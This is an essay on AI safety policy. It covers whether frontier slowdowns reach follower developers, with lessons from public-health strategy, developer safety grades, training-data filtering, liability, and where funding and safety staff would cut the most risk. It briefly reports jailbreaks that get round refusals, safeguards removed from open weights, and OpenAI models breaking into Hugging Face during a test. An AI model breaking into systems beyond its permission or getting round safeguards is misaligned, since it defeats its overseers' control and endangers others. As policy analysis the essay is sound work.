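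Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that in his personal opinion everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a similar response from the administration after companies asked for a broad exemption. In a survey of competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most respondents opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One respondent doubted that the law lets courts weigh safety benefits against harm to competition at all. If that is correct, guidance could make joint testing easier but would not make an agreement to pause lawful.

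At the end of September, the government brought six AI firms together to sign a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but not to slow down. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord may help good practice spread among the signatories, but it leaves them under pressure to hurry.

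Even a legal and well-enforced slowdown among the leading American companies would leave out most followers. Suppose those companies halve their pace for a year, and followers start six months behind. Followers that progress independently at the frontier's old speed will catch up by the end of the year, adding competitors at the front. Followers that depend on distillation and published methods will still be behind, because they will have less to copy and will slow down too. Real followers do some of both, and nobody has measured the proportions well enough to say how much a frontier slowdown would slow the rest of the field.

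## What would raise practice across the field, and would it reach the least careful developers?

A field-wide strategy would include the followers that a slowdown among the leading companies leaves out. But it assumes that a measure aimed at all developers will change practice at all of them, including those who most need to change. Rose made a similar assumption about most health risk factors. He argued that when a population's average blood pressure changes, the spread around it stays about the same, so people at the extremes shift along with everyone else. He suspected that severe obesity might be an exception, and later research on body weight supported him.

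### When the extremes don't follow the average

*Change in the Body Mass Index Distribution for Women* (Razak and Corsi, 2013) compared surveys of more than 730,000 women in 37 low- and middle-income countries. Body mass index (BMI) is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. When a country's median BMI rose by 1 point, the 95th percentile rose by about 1.6 points and the 5th percentile by about 0.6. In Namibia, the median rose from 22.0 to 22.8 between 1992 and 2006. Obesity doubled, from 6.8% to 13.7% of women, but the share who were underweight hardly changed.

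Penman and Johnson (2006), in *The Changing Shape of the Body Mass Index Distribution Curve*, found a similar pattern in Mississippi, where the upper tail of the BMI distribution lengthened between 1990 and 2003. They pointed out that Rose had compared different countries at one time and assumed that a single country would change in the same way over time. They wanted obesity prevention to return partly to focusing on the heaviest people.

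The same pattern can also support a population strategy. Bann, Fitzsimons and Johnson (2020), in *Determinants of the population health distribution*, studied 6,943 people born in Britain in 1958. At age 45, physical inactivity was associated with an extra 1.6 points of BMI near the top of the distribution, 0.6 in the middle, and no clear difference near the bottom. If inactivity causes the extra weight, getting everybody to exercise would help the heaviest people most, which would narrow the spread as well as lower the average. But being heavy may also make people less active, so the true effect could be smaller.

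### Who responds to a measure?

Another objection to Rose's strategy is that population-wide measures can widen health inequalities, because better-off people are more able to benefit from them. *A conceptual framework for selecting appropriate populations for public health interventions* summarises Frohlich and Potvin's version of this argument. McLaren and colleagues replied in 2010 that population-wide measures need not have this effect. They distinguished "agentic" measures, which rely on people to change their own behaviour and sustain the change, from structural measures.

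Capewell and Graham give examples of both. In a German heart disease programme that relied on advice from professionals and the media, high cholesterol became less common only in the upper social groups. After American manufacturers began adding folic acid to cereals, the gap in blood folate between social groups shrank by about two-thirds. But structural measures don't remove every gap. Ontario banned smoking in enclosed public places and workplaces, but 34% of adults who hadn't finished secondary school still smoked, compared with 11% of university graduates.

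Britain's salt reduction programme made people's diets less salty, mainly by changing the food on sale. From 2003 the government set voluntary salt targets for each type of food, and lowered them in stages so that customers wouldn't notice the change. Gressier, Sassi and Frost (2021), in *Contribution of reformulation, product renewal, and changes in consumer behavior*, used food diaries to compare 2008/09 with 2016/17. Sodium intake fell by 16%. About three-quarters of the fall in the average diet's saltiness came from manufacturers putting less salt in existing products, and only a tenth came from people choosing different ones. The effect was similar at every level of income and education.

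Food diaries are unreliable about the salt people add themselves, and the results from urine tests are less encouraging. *Estimating the Potential Impact of the 2024 UK Salt Reduction Targets* (Bandy, Amies-Cull and colleagues, 2026) reports that salt intake fell from 9.5 grams a day in 2003 to 8.1 in 2011, then rose to 8.4 by 2017–18. Food companies had met only half of the 2017 targets for groceries, and the salt content of groceries barely changed between 2015 and 2020. Bandy and colleagues estimate that meeting the 2024 targets in full would have prevented 103,000 cases of heart disease and 25,000 strokes over 20 years.

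Cutting the salt in bread is a structural measure for the people who eat it, because they benefit without having to do anything, but a voluntary salt target is an agentic measure for the company that bakes it, because the company has to choose to comply. By analogy, safeguards built into a popular base model can reach the developers who build on it without any effort on their part, but if the safeguards are voluntary, the company that trains the model has to choose to adopt them.

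### How far apart are AI developers?

The best-known ratings of developers come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. FLI collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded the companies on the American scale from F (0) to A (4.0).

| Developer | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Score | Safety framework | Current harms |
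|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- | C- |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The three frontier developers average 2.3. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, all known for open-weight models, average 0.6. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* had already described a clear divide between the top three and the rest in December 2025. Since then, three of the lower-scoring companies have lost ground and only Meta has gained, so the spread seems to have widened. Some of the change may come from the scoring, because the institute added measures of harmful incidents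 and military use between the two editions.

These grades partly measure openness. FLI relies mainly on what companies publish, and acknowledges that it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer its survey, so the experts had less evidence about them. The index's 37 indicators also include answering the survey and signing a 2025 statement against superintelligence that FLI organised. A company could lose marks on both indicators and still test its models carefully.

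Direct tests of models avoid this problem and also show a large gap. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested DeepSeek's models against American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak (a way of wording a request to get round refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The centre has an obvious national interest in the comparison, but a biased choice of questions would not easily explain so large a gap.

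However, more capable developers don't always have better practices. In Stanford's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* for 2025, IBM scored 95 out of 100 although its models are well behind the frontier, while xAI scored 14. The index covers only what companies disclose, but it suggests that a developer behind the frontier can be open if it wants to be, perhaps because its business customers ask for it.

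Field-wide measures differ in how they could close these gaps and in who can avoid them.

| Measure | How it raises practice | Who can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standards | Developers promise the same precautions in public, so others can check | Any developer that doesn't sign, or signs and does little |
| Shared testing tools | Finding faults becomes cheaper | A developer that ignores the results |
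| Safeguards built into data and base models | Developers who build on them inherit the protection | A developer that trains its own model or uses an unprotected one |
| Conditions set by model hosts and cloud providers | Developers must meet them to use the service | A developer with its own computers or another host |
| Liability and reporting duties | Carelessness becomes more expensive or harder to hide | A developer that is abroad, untraceable or nearly broke |

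### Voluntary standards and shared tests

In May 2024, sixteen companies, including Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the next summit, in February 2025. More than a year after that deadline, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers were still urging Mistral and Z.ai to publish a full framework.

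The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has more force because following it is one way to comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it within weeks. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories. A year later, experts gave Mistral an F, which suggests that signing the code is weak evidence of good practice. However, they also marked Mistral down for lacking things the code doesn't require, such as a strategy for preventing human extinction.

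Companies can also withdraw from their promises. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. The salt programme also eroded once the government's campaigning faded, but anyone can still measure the salt in a loaf of bread. FLI complains that the safety frameworks, by contrast, often have no numerical limits, so nobody can say for certain when a company has broken one.

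Shared testing tools make it easier for developers to act voluntarily. The UK's AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool in which one AI model holds many staged conversations with another and a third scores the results. Its first trial covered 14 models from several companies. A small developer can use such tools without hiring a team to write tests, and outsiders can use them on any model they have access to, whether or not its developer agrees. Outsiders can therefore examine an open-weight model more easily than a prototype inside a frontier company. But testing only finds faults, and it is unclear how many small developers run these tools or change anything afterwards.

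### Safeguards inside the model

Anyone with a model's weights can cheaply remove its refusals. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues thought that unlearning, in which a developer tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a trained model, would be harder to undo. Later that year, Łucki and colleagues tested this in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* and recovered most of the hazardous knowledge that a leading method was supposed to have erased.

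Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data works better than adding safeguards after training. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data with text about biological threats removed. The models resisted attempts to retrain them with up to 300 million tokens of text on the subject, more than ten times the resistance that safeguards added after training had provided. Filtering increased the computation required by less than 1% and did not visibly harm the models' other abilities.

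That is about as close as AI safety has come to reformulated bread, because everyone who builds on a filtered model gets the protection free. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool. They were also small, and a much larger model might work out some of what the filter removed. Filtering is less promising against hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. Removing virology to frustrate terrorists could also hinder medical students and vaccine researchers, and Bernardi and colleagues expect most restrictions on what a model can do to hinder legitimate uses in this way.

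A developer can also measure how badly its safeguards might fail. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained a version to be as harmful as they could make it in biology and hacking. That version did worse than o3, a closed model OpenAI already sold, and was only slightly better at biology than open-weight models from other companies. OpenAI took this as evidence that the release would add little risk.

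Few developers do this much, and GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's potentially harmful biology tasks. Filtering is cheap, so cost alone doesn't explain why a developer would skip it. The developer may see no commercial benefit, or may worry that its model will lose useful knowledge.

### Hosts and cloud providers

Models banned from one site can easily move to another. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, banned models that imitate real people after pressure from a card payment processor. Two months later the news site 404 Media reported, in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the removed models to Hugging Face. The ban may still have made the models harder for casual users to find, but nobody has measured whether it reduced the number of deepfakes.

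The episode also shows that payment companies can apply the pressure. Civitai could ignore its critics as long as it could take payments. A handful of card networks serve almost every commercial site, so their conditions are harder to avoid than a single host's. But this is a rather alarming way to make policy, because a payment company answers to nobody for its judgement about which models are acceptable.

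Cloud providers could refuse to train a large model for a customer who hasn't done certain tests. The US Commerce Department took a step in that direction in January 2024 by proposing that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report large training runs. A testing requirement would reach start-ups that rent all their computing power, but it would miss companies with their own data centres and Chinese developers that use Chinese clouds. It would also do little about people who adapt an existing model, since a small job looks like any other customer's work.

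### Legal duties on everyone

China comes closest to imposing a legal duty on every developer. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national rules on content and data. Services capable of influencing public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register. By the end of March 2025, the regulator had registered 346 services, far more than the number of companies near the frontier. FLI's reviewers thought the grades of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflected these rules rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. Z.ai and Alibaba do better on current harms than Meta, xAI or Mistral, which fits that view, though DeepSeek works under the same rules and got a D-.

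The same grades show the limits of the Chinese approach. All three companies failed on existential safety, which covers planning for the most extreme risks, and FLI called their reliance on government guidance "complete passivity". The rules mainly govern what public services show people in China and do much less to control what people abroad do with downloaded weights.

Liability gives developers a reason to prevent harm they expect to pay for, and a court doesn't need a coverage threshold to decide who is responsible. Families have brought a growing number of wrongful-death claims against OpenAI and Google over suicides. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, claiming that ChatGPT harms minors and using consumer-protection arguments from New Mexico's case against Meta.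 The same arguments could apply to a small chatbot company, but officials with limited budgets sue large companies first.

Liability does least to deter small companies that could do great damage. Suppose a start-up with $20 million in assets plans a release that has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million, but the start-up can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $200,000. It would expect to lose money by spending $1 million on a precaution that removed the danger, even though the precaution would prevent ten times that much expected harm. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap between the company's expected loss and the total expected harm, if an insurer could work out what to charge.

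Open-weight developers may also escape liability in other ways. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new product liability directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. This seems fair to hobbyists, who could otherwise be ruined, but a scam victim may have nobody to sue even if they could trace the model.

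A duty to report incidents is a lighter burden, because a developer with no incidents has little to do. The US government's Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting in October 2026 and, according to Hashim and Irwin, assigned an official to set up ways to report incidents. There is little good data about which developers cause harm, and a universal duty would help with this, but only if developers look for incidents.

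### What compliance costs a small developer

The most detailed cost estimates come from Europe and concern "high-risk" uses of AI, such as scoring loan applicants. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that a typical high-risk system would cost about €170,000 to supply. Meeting the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000, and checking compliance another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total increase of 5–9%.

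A company that has no formal quality management system would pay far more. The study behind the Commission's figures, by Renda and colleagues, estimated that setting one up would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it another €71,400 a year. For a firm with €10 million in annual revenue, the upper setup estimate is 3.3% of a year's revenue. A new company with six employees does not have such a system, while a bank or a maker of medical devices probably does.

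These forecasts are rough because they were made before the law was final, and they cover systems that make decisions about people, not the training of powerful models. But they show how much the cost depends on the type of duty. If 10,000 small developers each spent €10,000 on compliance, the total would be €100 million. If each had to set up quality management at €250,000, the total would be €2.5 billion, most of it spent by companies that were never going to hurt anyone. That cost corresponds to the drug side effects in Zulman and colleagues' model.

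### Do the careful lose ground to the reckless?

A measure that only careful companies adopt might do worse than fail to reach the others. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that it could raise the chance of catastrophe, which is what "P(doom)" means. The argument has four premises:

1. Companies with more capable AI improve it faster.
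2. Careful companies develop capabilities more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without strong advocacy and policy work, careful companies will adopt more of the safety methods that researchers invent.

Each new method then slows the careful companies a little more. The reckless ones pull ahead, attract investment and use their better models to improve even faster, until the leading companies are those that took the fewest precautions. The essay therefore predicts that, under weak regulation, strong research leads to a worse outcome than weak research. Its best case is strong research with strong regulation, because every company then has to adopt the methods.

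FLI's grades support the fourth premise, because practice is very uneven and the lowest-graded companies have been slow to adopt methods that others publish. The third premise is plausible for companies with equally capable models, but a reckless company well behind the frontier may be less dangerous than a careful one with a much stronger model.

The second premise has some support. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract when it refused to allow unrestricted use of its models, and it has postponed a training run. But the size of the effect matters. If safety work slows a company by 10%, it will be about five weeks behind an otherwise equal rival after a year and ten weeks after two. The best open-weight models are three to seven months behind the frontier, so a careful leader could keep up safety work at that pace for some time before a reckless follower caught up. A frontier company only a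 few weeks ahead of its rival could be overtaken much sooner.

In hacking, open-weight models have moved closer to the frontier since 2025. This is evidence against the first premise, because if being ahead made companies faster, the gap should have widened. Followers can copy, which may cancel some of the leaders' advantage. Automated AI research could still widen the gap, because a frontier developer can keep its best research model to itself.

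So far, the companies with the best safety grades also have the most capable models. This counts against the argument but doesn't refute it. Being ahead may allow a company to be careful, by bringing in money for safety teams and giving it time to spare. If so, the sequence of events the essay describes would begin only once a careful company lost its lead.

The retreat from pause pledges suggests that reckless developers can lower everyone's standards just by being in the race, even if they don't win it, as the race models also predict. The essay's remedy, regulation that covers every company, would address this danger as well as the one the essay describes.

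Its author lists several ways the argument could be wrong. The least careful companies may adopt some of the new methods, business customers may prefer safer suppliers, and a reckless company may have to undo its work after a serious failure. Some safety methods may also require almost no extra resources, and the argument applies least to these. Months of testing before each release might cause a developer to lose its lead, but filtering training data with less than 1% of the computing will not.

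### Reducing the damage whoever builds the model

All these measures are meant to change what developers make or release. Bernardi and colleagues argue that this becomes less practical as training gets cheaper. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million in computing power in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Twenty-nine organisations had trained models with more compute than GPT-3 by 2024. A government that wanted to control a fixed level of capability would have to supervise more developers every year, including smaller ones, and eventually perhaps individuals.

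They propose putting more effort into societal adaptation, which means reducing the harm from a capability while taking its spread as given. Climate policy has a similar division between cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer world, and Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to preparation. They describe how an AI system leads to harm as a chain from development to diffusion, use, initial harm and wider impact. Adaptation acts on the last three links. If criminals use AI to write convincing emails that trick staff into giving away passwords, a company has three kinds of response:

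| Response | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Makes the harmful use harder or less attractive | Keep staff names and contact details off the internet |
| Defence | Stops the attempt from succeeding | Let only a few people reach sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval |
| Remedy | Limits the damage after it succeeds | Store false documents among the real ones, so that stolen files are less useful |

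None of this requires anyone to know which model the criminals used or to influence its developer, so it works equally well against a frontier model, a stolen one, or an old open-weight one on somebody's laptop. Bernardi and colleagues offer their examples as illustrations and make no claim about how well they work.

Two essays from 2025 develop the idea. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*, Helen Toner argues that governments should use the capability lag, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and argue that AI policy should centre on resilience. They think trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands would concentrate power and leave society fragile if the attempt failed.

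One example comes from biology, where companies that make DNA to order use software to check for dangerous orders. Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* in October 2025 that this software missed many versions of harmful proteins that AI tools had redesigned. The software's makers spent months updating it, after which it caught on average about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The updates helped every supplier that installed them, whichever AI tool had redesigned the protein. However, some suppliers don't check orders, so a determined customer could look for one.

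Adaptation helps least when a harm arrives too quickly or can't be reversed. Bernardi and colleagues apply it to a gradual loss of control, in which people rely more and more on AI to make decisions. Measures such as better passwords would do little against a system already able to defeat its developer's defences.

Protection can also be as uneven as it is in a public health campaign. A large bank can hire people to fix software flaws within days of learning about them, while a small hospital may run the same old system for years. Training staff to recognise fraudulent emails is an agentic measure, meaning that it relies on each organisation's own effort, and the organisations with the most time and money will probably do it best. Software that installs its own security updates is a structural measure, and it protects the hospital even if nobody there has thought about AI.

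## Where would additional money and staff reduce risk most?

Protecting a hospital from AI-assisted attacks, filtering a base model's training data and inspecting a frontier company all take money and skilled people. Someone with a limited budget should spend each additional dollar where it reduces expected harm the most. This may not be where most of the harm arises, because some harm is very expensive to prevent and some developers won't cooperate however much money they are offered.

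If h is a group's expected harm and k is the share of it that the next $1 million would remove, then

harm removed = h × k

A planner should compare this product across the groups, and do so again after each round of spending, because both h and k usually fall as the easy improvements run out.

### Five frontier developers and fifty followers

The probabilities and costs in this example are invented. Five frontier developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and fifty followers each have a 0.1% chance. The example assumes that the risks are independent and every catastrophe is equally bad. The chance that nobody causes one is 0.98⁵ × 0.999⁵⁰, or 86.0%, so the chance of at least one is 14.0%. In the second row of the table, each follower's chance is 0.5% instead.

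| Each follower's chance | No extra effort | Halve the risk at all five frontier developers | Halve the risk at all fifty followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14.0% | 9.5% | 11.8% |
| 0.5% | 30% | 26% | 20% |

The better programme differs between the two rows because the followers' combined risk is half the frontier developers' risk in the first row and two and a half times the frontier developers' risk in the second.

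The comparison so far ignores cost. Suppose halving the risk at any one developer costs $10 million, so the frontier programme costs $50 million and the follower programme $500 million. In the second row, each $10 million removes about 0.7 percentage points of risk at the frontier and 0.2 among followers. A funder with $10 million should therefore start at the frontier, even though followers account for about 70% of the risk. Followers become the better target only if halving the risk at one of them costs less than about a quarter as much as at a frontier developer. In the first row, it would have to cost less than a twentieth as much.

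Reaching followers one at a time is unlikely to be that cheap, but reaching them through a shared supplier might be. If thirty of the fifty build on the same base model, and its maker can halve their risk by filtering the training data, a single $10 million project removes about 5.5 points in the second row and 1.3 in the first, where the same money spent at one frontier developer removes 0.9. This works only for risks that filtering can reduce, such as help with biological weapons.

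Shared base models also weaken the assumption that followers fail independently. If one flaw would make all thirty followers fail together, they are more like one risky developer than thirty, and the table overstates the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe.

The best target can also change as funders spend more. Suppose halving either group's risk in the first row costs $50 million. The first $50 million should go to the frontier, which lowers the total from 14.0% to 9.5%. The two groups then have about the same risk, and the next $50 million lowers the total to about 7.2% whichever group receives it. A funder who kept paying for frontier work after that would reduce risk less with each further payment.

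### Where the people and money are now

The value of another researcher or dollar depends partly on how many the field already has. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The same author counted 300 and 100 in 2022.

| Where technical safety staff worked in 2025 | Estimated full-time staff |
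|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 |
| OpenAI | 15 |
| Meta | 5 |
| AISI, METR and Apollo Research, which test models | 100 |
| Everyone else | About 410 |

On these figures, the three frontier companies had only about 14% of the technical staff. But the author made what they called an intuitive guess based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and counted only teams that worked full-time on safety. One commenter put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. Olson (2026) suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the industry's safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight, or a few hundred people. Anthropic has since said it is moving more than 100 additional staff to safety and security, over twice as many as the count gave it in 2025.

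The lists include about 45 people at organisations in China, or 4% of the total, which is very few given that Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models. The true share is probably higher, because someone working mainly from English-language pages would miss many Chinese researchers. Neither list shows how many people elsewhere work on problems that matter to followers.

Money has grown faster than staff. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders whose figures total about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving, a foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, accounts for more than half of the 2026 total. The figures are often best guesses, some money appears twice when one funder gives to another, and Coefficient's $1 billion also covers other catastrophic risks. Still, even half that rise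 would far outpace growth in the number of people in the field, which *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* found to be 20–30% a year.

Experienced people, including grantmaking staff, may therefore be scarcer than money. The thirteen funders together have about 140 staff working on AI safety grants, so each staff member would handle an average of $13 million in 2026.

Manifund doesn't divide the money between frontier developers and the rest of the field, and many grants would be hard to classify. Some funders lean one way. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering a $5–20 million prize for starting mutual inspections among frontier companies. The Astralis Foundation aims to mobilise about $100 million in 2026, partly to build up AI safety in Europe and Asia, including China. Since few other funders concentrate on Chinese developers, the first good projects there may be worth more than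 another project at a frontier company, if the developers cooperate.

### Working inside frontier companies

A researcher inside a frontier company can study models that outsiders haven't seen and influence decisions before they become public. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) described moving from the funder now called Coefficient Giving to a job helping to design Claude's character. An outsider could criticise that design but would have much less chance to change it. OpenAI also relied on its own tests when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

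Staff can also put pressure on their employers, even without resigning. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers leading a rebellion at companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. When a researcher resigned from Anthropic that September with a warning about catastrophe, important colleagues who stayed at the company publicly endorsed the warning (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, 2026).

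The best reply is that safety staff have only as much authority as management gives them, while their work helps the company stay competitive. In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research teams as its head of safety left. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, called this the latest in a long line of safety departures and disbanded teams. But the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra two months later, so the merger didn't end its safety staff's influence.

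In an open letter on 1 December 2026, Shaya Zarkesh, who led Anthropic's research infrastructure team, criticized the company's belief that it must lead because only it will take the right precautions. Zarkesh thinks this belief has sped up the AI race and made cooperation harder (Faisal, 2026, *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*). If that is right, a safety researcher can make each model safer and still raise the total risk by helping the company compete. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, but it would be smaller for a researcher who finds faults than for one whose work makes the next model easier to sell.

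### Working outside them

In the letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) asked researchers he had trained, and others who had built on his work, to leave these companies. He argued that the companies' safety efforts are not slowing a dangerous race enough, because they sometimes conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He wants more people at places such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work.

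Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, gave a different reason for leaving. Benton, who was about to join METR, argued that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. Governments are unlikely to restrain what they can't see, so Benton wanted outside assessors to show that independent checks are possible. This argument doesn't require building an alternative to the frontier companies' models, but LawZero's does, at least if the aim is to replace those models. For that, $200 million is only about a fifth of the yearly spending that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested as a threshold for special oversight of a company. Bengio says there is a plan to raise billions more.

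The strongest reply to both is that the companies will continue without the people who leave. Bengio grants that insiders have far more information and resources to change things. Benton says some former colleagues fear that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop.

In the earlier example, suppose the safety team at one of the five frontier developers leaves, and that company's chance of causing a catastrophe doubles from 2% to 4%. With each follower at 0.1%, the total risk rises from 14.0% to 15.8%. To bring it back to 14.0%, the team's work outside the company would have to cut the risk at all five developers by about a sixth. An evaluator whose findings lead to a law might manage that, because a law covers every company. Someone who writes critical reports that the companies can ignore probably wouldn't. But if the company hires equally good replacements, its risk doesn't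 rise, and any useful work outside is a gain.

Safety researchers have a reason to spread out across organisations. METR had only about 31 technical staff in 2025, so the first few evaluators with experience inside a frontier developer could add a great deal. If a developer's whole safety team left for METR at once, the developer would lose much more than if one member left, and METR might struggle to use them all.

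### Working where people use AI

The LessWrong essay that drew lessons from aviation and banking argues for directing effort to a third group, the many organisations that deploy AI. Its main point is that safety depends on how a system operates where it is deployed, which the developer often can't see. The same model might be harmless summarising a bank's meetings but harmful deciding who gets a loan. American bank regulators already expect each bank to manage the risks of the models it uses, including those it buys.

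The essay proposes matching staffing to the number of people an organisation's AI affects. An organisation whose AI affects fewer than 1,000 people a week would need one part-time person with the authority to stop the AI. One whose AI affects more than a million would need a dedicated team, with separate people to validate the system and audit the work.

It also argues that the field is short of jobs rather than people, because MATS, a research training programme, accepts only 4–7% of its applicants. That is weak evidence, since many people apply to several programmes and some of those turned down may not be ready for the work. A growing field also needs experienced supervisors, and funders can't produce them quickly.

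The best reply to the essay is that deployers can do little about the worst risks. The OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer could have used the prototype, and a criminal using an open-weight model won't adopt safety practices. The essay concedes that addressing risks such as AI-assisted pandemics requires developers to build models without the dangerous capability. Its argument is much stronger for biased loan decisions, agents with too much access to company files, and chatbots that give bad medical advice.

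A donor and a job-seeker can reasonably reach different answers. Frontier companies can pay their own safety staff, and banks and hospitals have legal and commercial reasons to pay theirs, so a donor who covered those salaries might only save the employer money. Independent evaluators have fewer sources of income that don't depend on the companies they judge. Donations may therefore do the most good outside the companies, even if a particular researcher would do the most good inside one.

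Even so, much of that money could soon come from the AI industry. The Next Web reports an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have about $370 billion in combined philanthropic assets. Giving away 10% a year would provide $37 billion for all causes, not just AI safety, which is twenty times what Manifund's funders expect to give in 2026. The Next Web warns that independent scrutiny would then depend on the companies' valuations. Astralis avoids part of this problem by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees. A few more funders with the same rule would be valuable even if they gave much less.

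### Can frontier methods reach followers in time?

Work at the frontier could also protect followers, if it produces methods that they adopt before they reach the same capability. Let L be the capability lag, D the time it takes to develop a usable method after the frontier reaches the capability, and A the time followers take to adopt it. The method arrives in time if

D + A < L

If the lag is six months and adoption takes four, researchers would have two months to produce the method. Measured lags range from three to seven months, so there is little room for delay. Frontier developers' private lead before release adds some time.

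Adoption has often been slower than that. Google DeepMind's safety framework came eight months after Anthropic's, and Mistral and Z.ai still had no full framework more than a year after their deadline. But a framework commits a company to future sacrifices, so developers may be quicker to adopt a free testing tool or a data filter.

Researchers can gain time by starting work on safeguards before the dangerous capability arrives, which can make D zero or negative. O'Brien and colleagues did this with data filtering, testing it on small models that posed little danger. Frontier companies can also lengthen the lag by withholding a model from the public while they work on safeguards, because this keeps followers from training on its outputs.

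The method also has to work on followers' models. Automatic filters on users' requests, monitoring and account closures do nothing once someone has downloaded the weights. Much of the good safety work at frontier companies could therefore fail to help open-weight developers, however quickly the companies publish it. A funder who wants frontier research to benefit the whole field should favour methods that still work after someone downloads a model and trains it further, even if simpler methods would be enough for a closed model.

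Finally, enough followers have to use the method. Suppose each follower's chance is 0.5%, as in one version of the example, and a new method halves the risk at every developer that adopts it. If only the five frontier developers adopt it, the total falls from 30% to 26%. Thirty of the fifty followers would also have to adopt it to bring the total down to 20%, the same total as halving the risk at every follower directly. Persuading the maker of one popular base model to adopt the method might bring in most of those thirty. For weakest-link problems, even thirty could be too few.

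Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a safety standards body that could help methods spread. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. The body would help followers if it published standards they could afford to meet, but most would have little use for standards written only for developers with closed models and large safety teams.

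### Which should come first?

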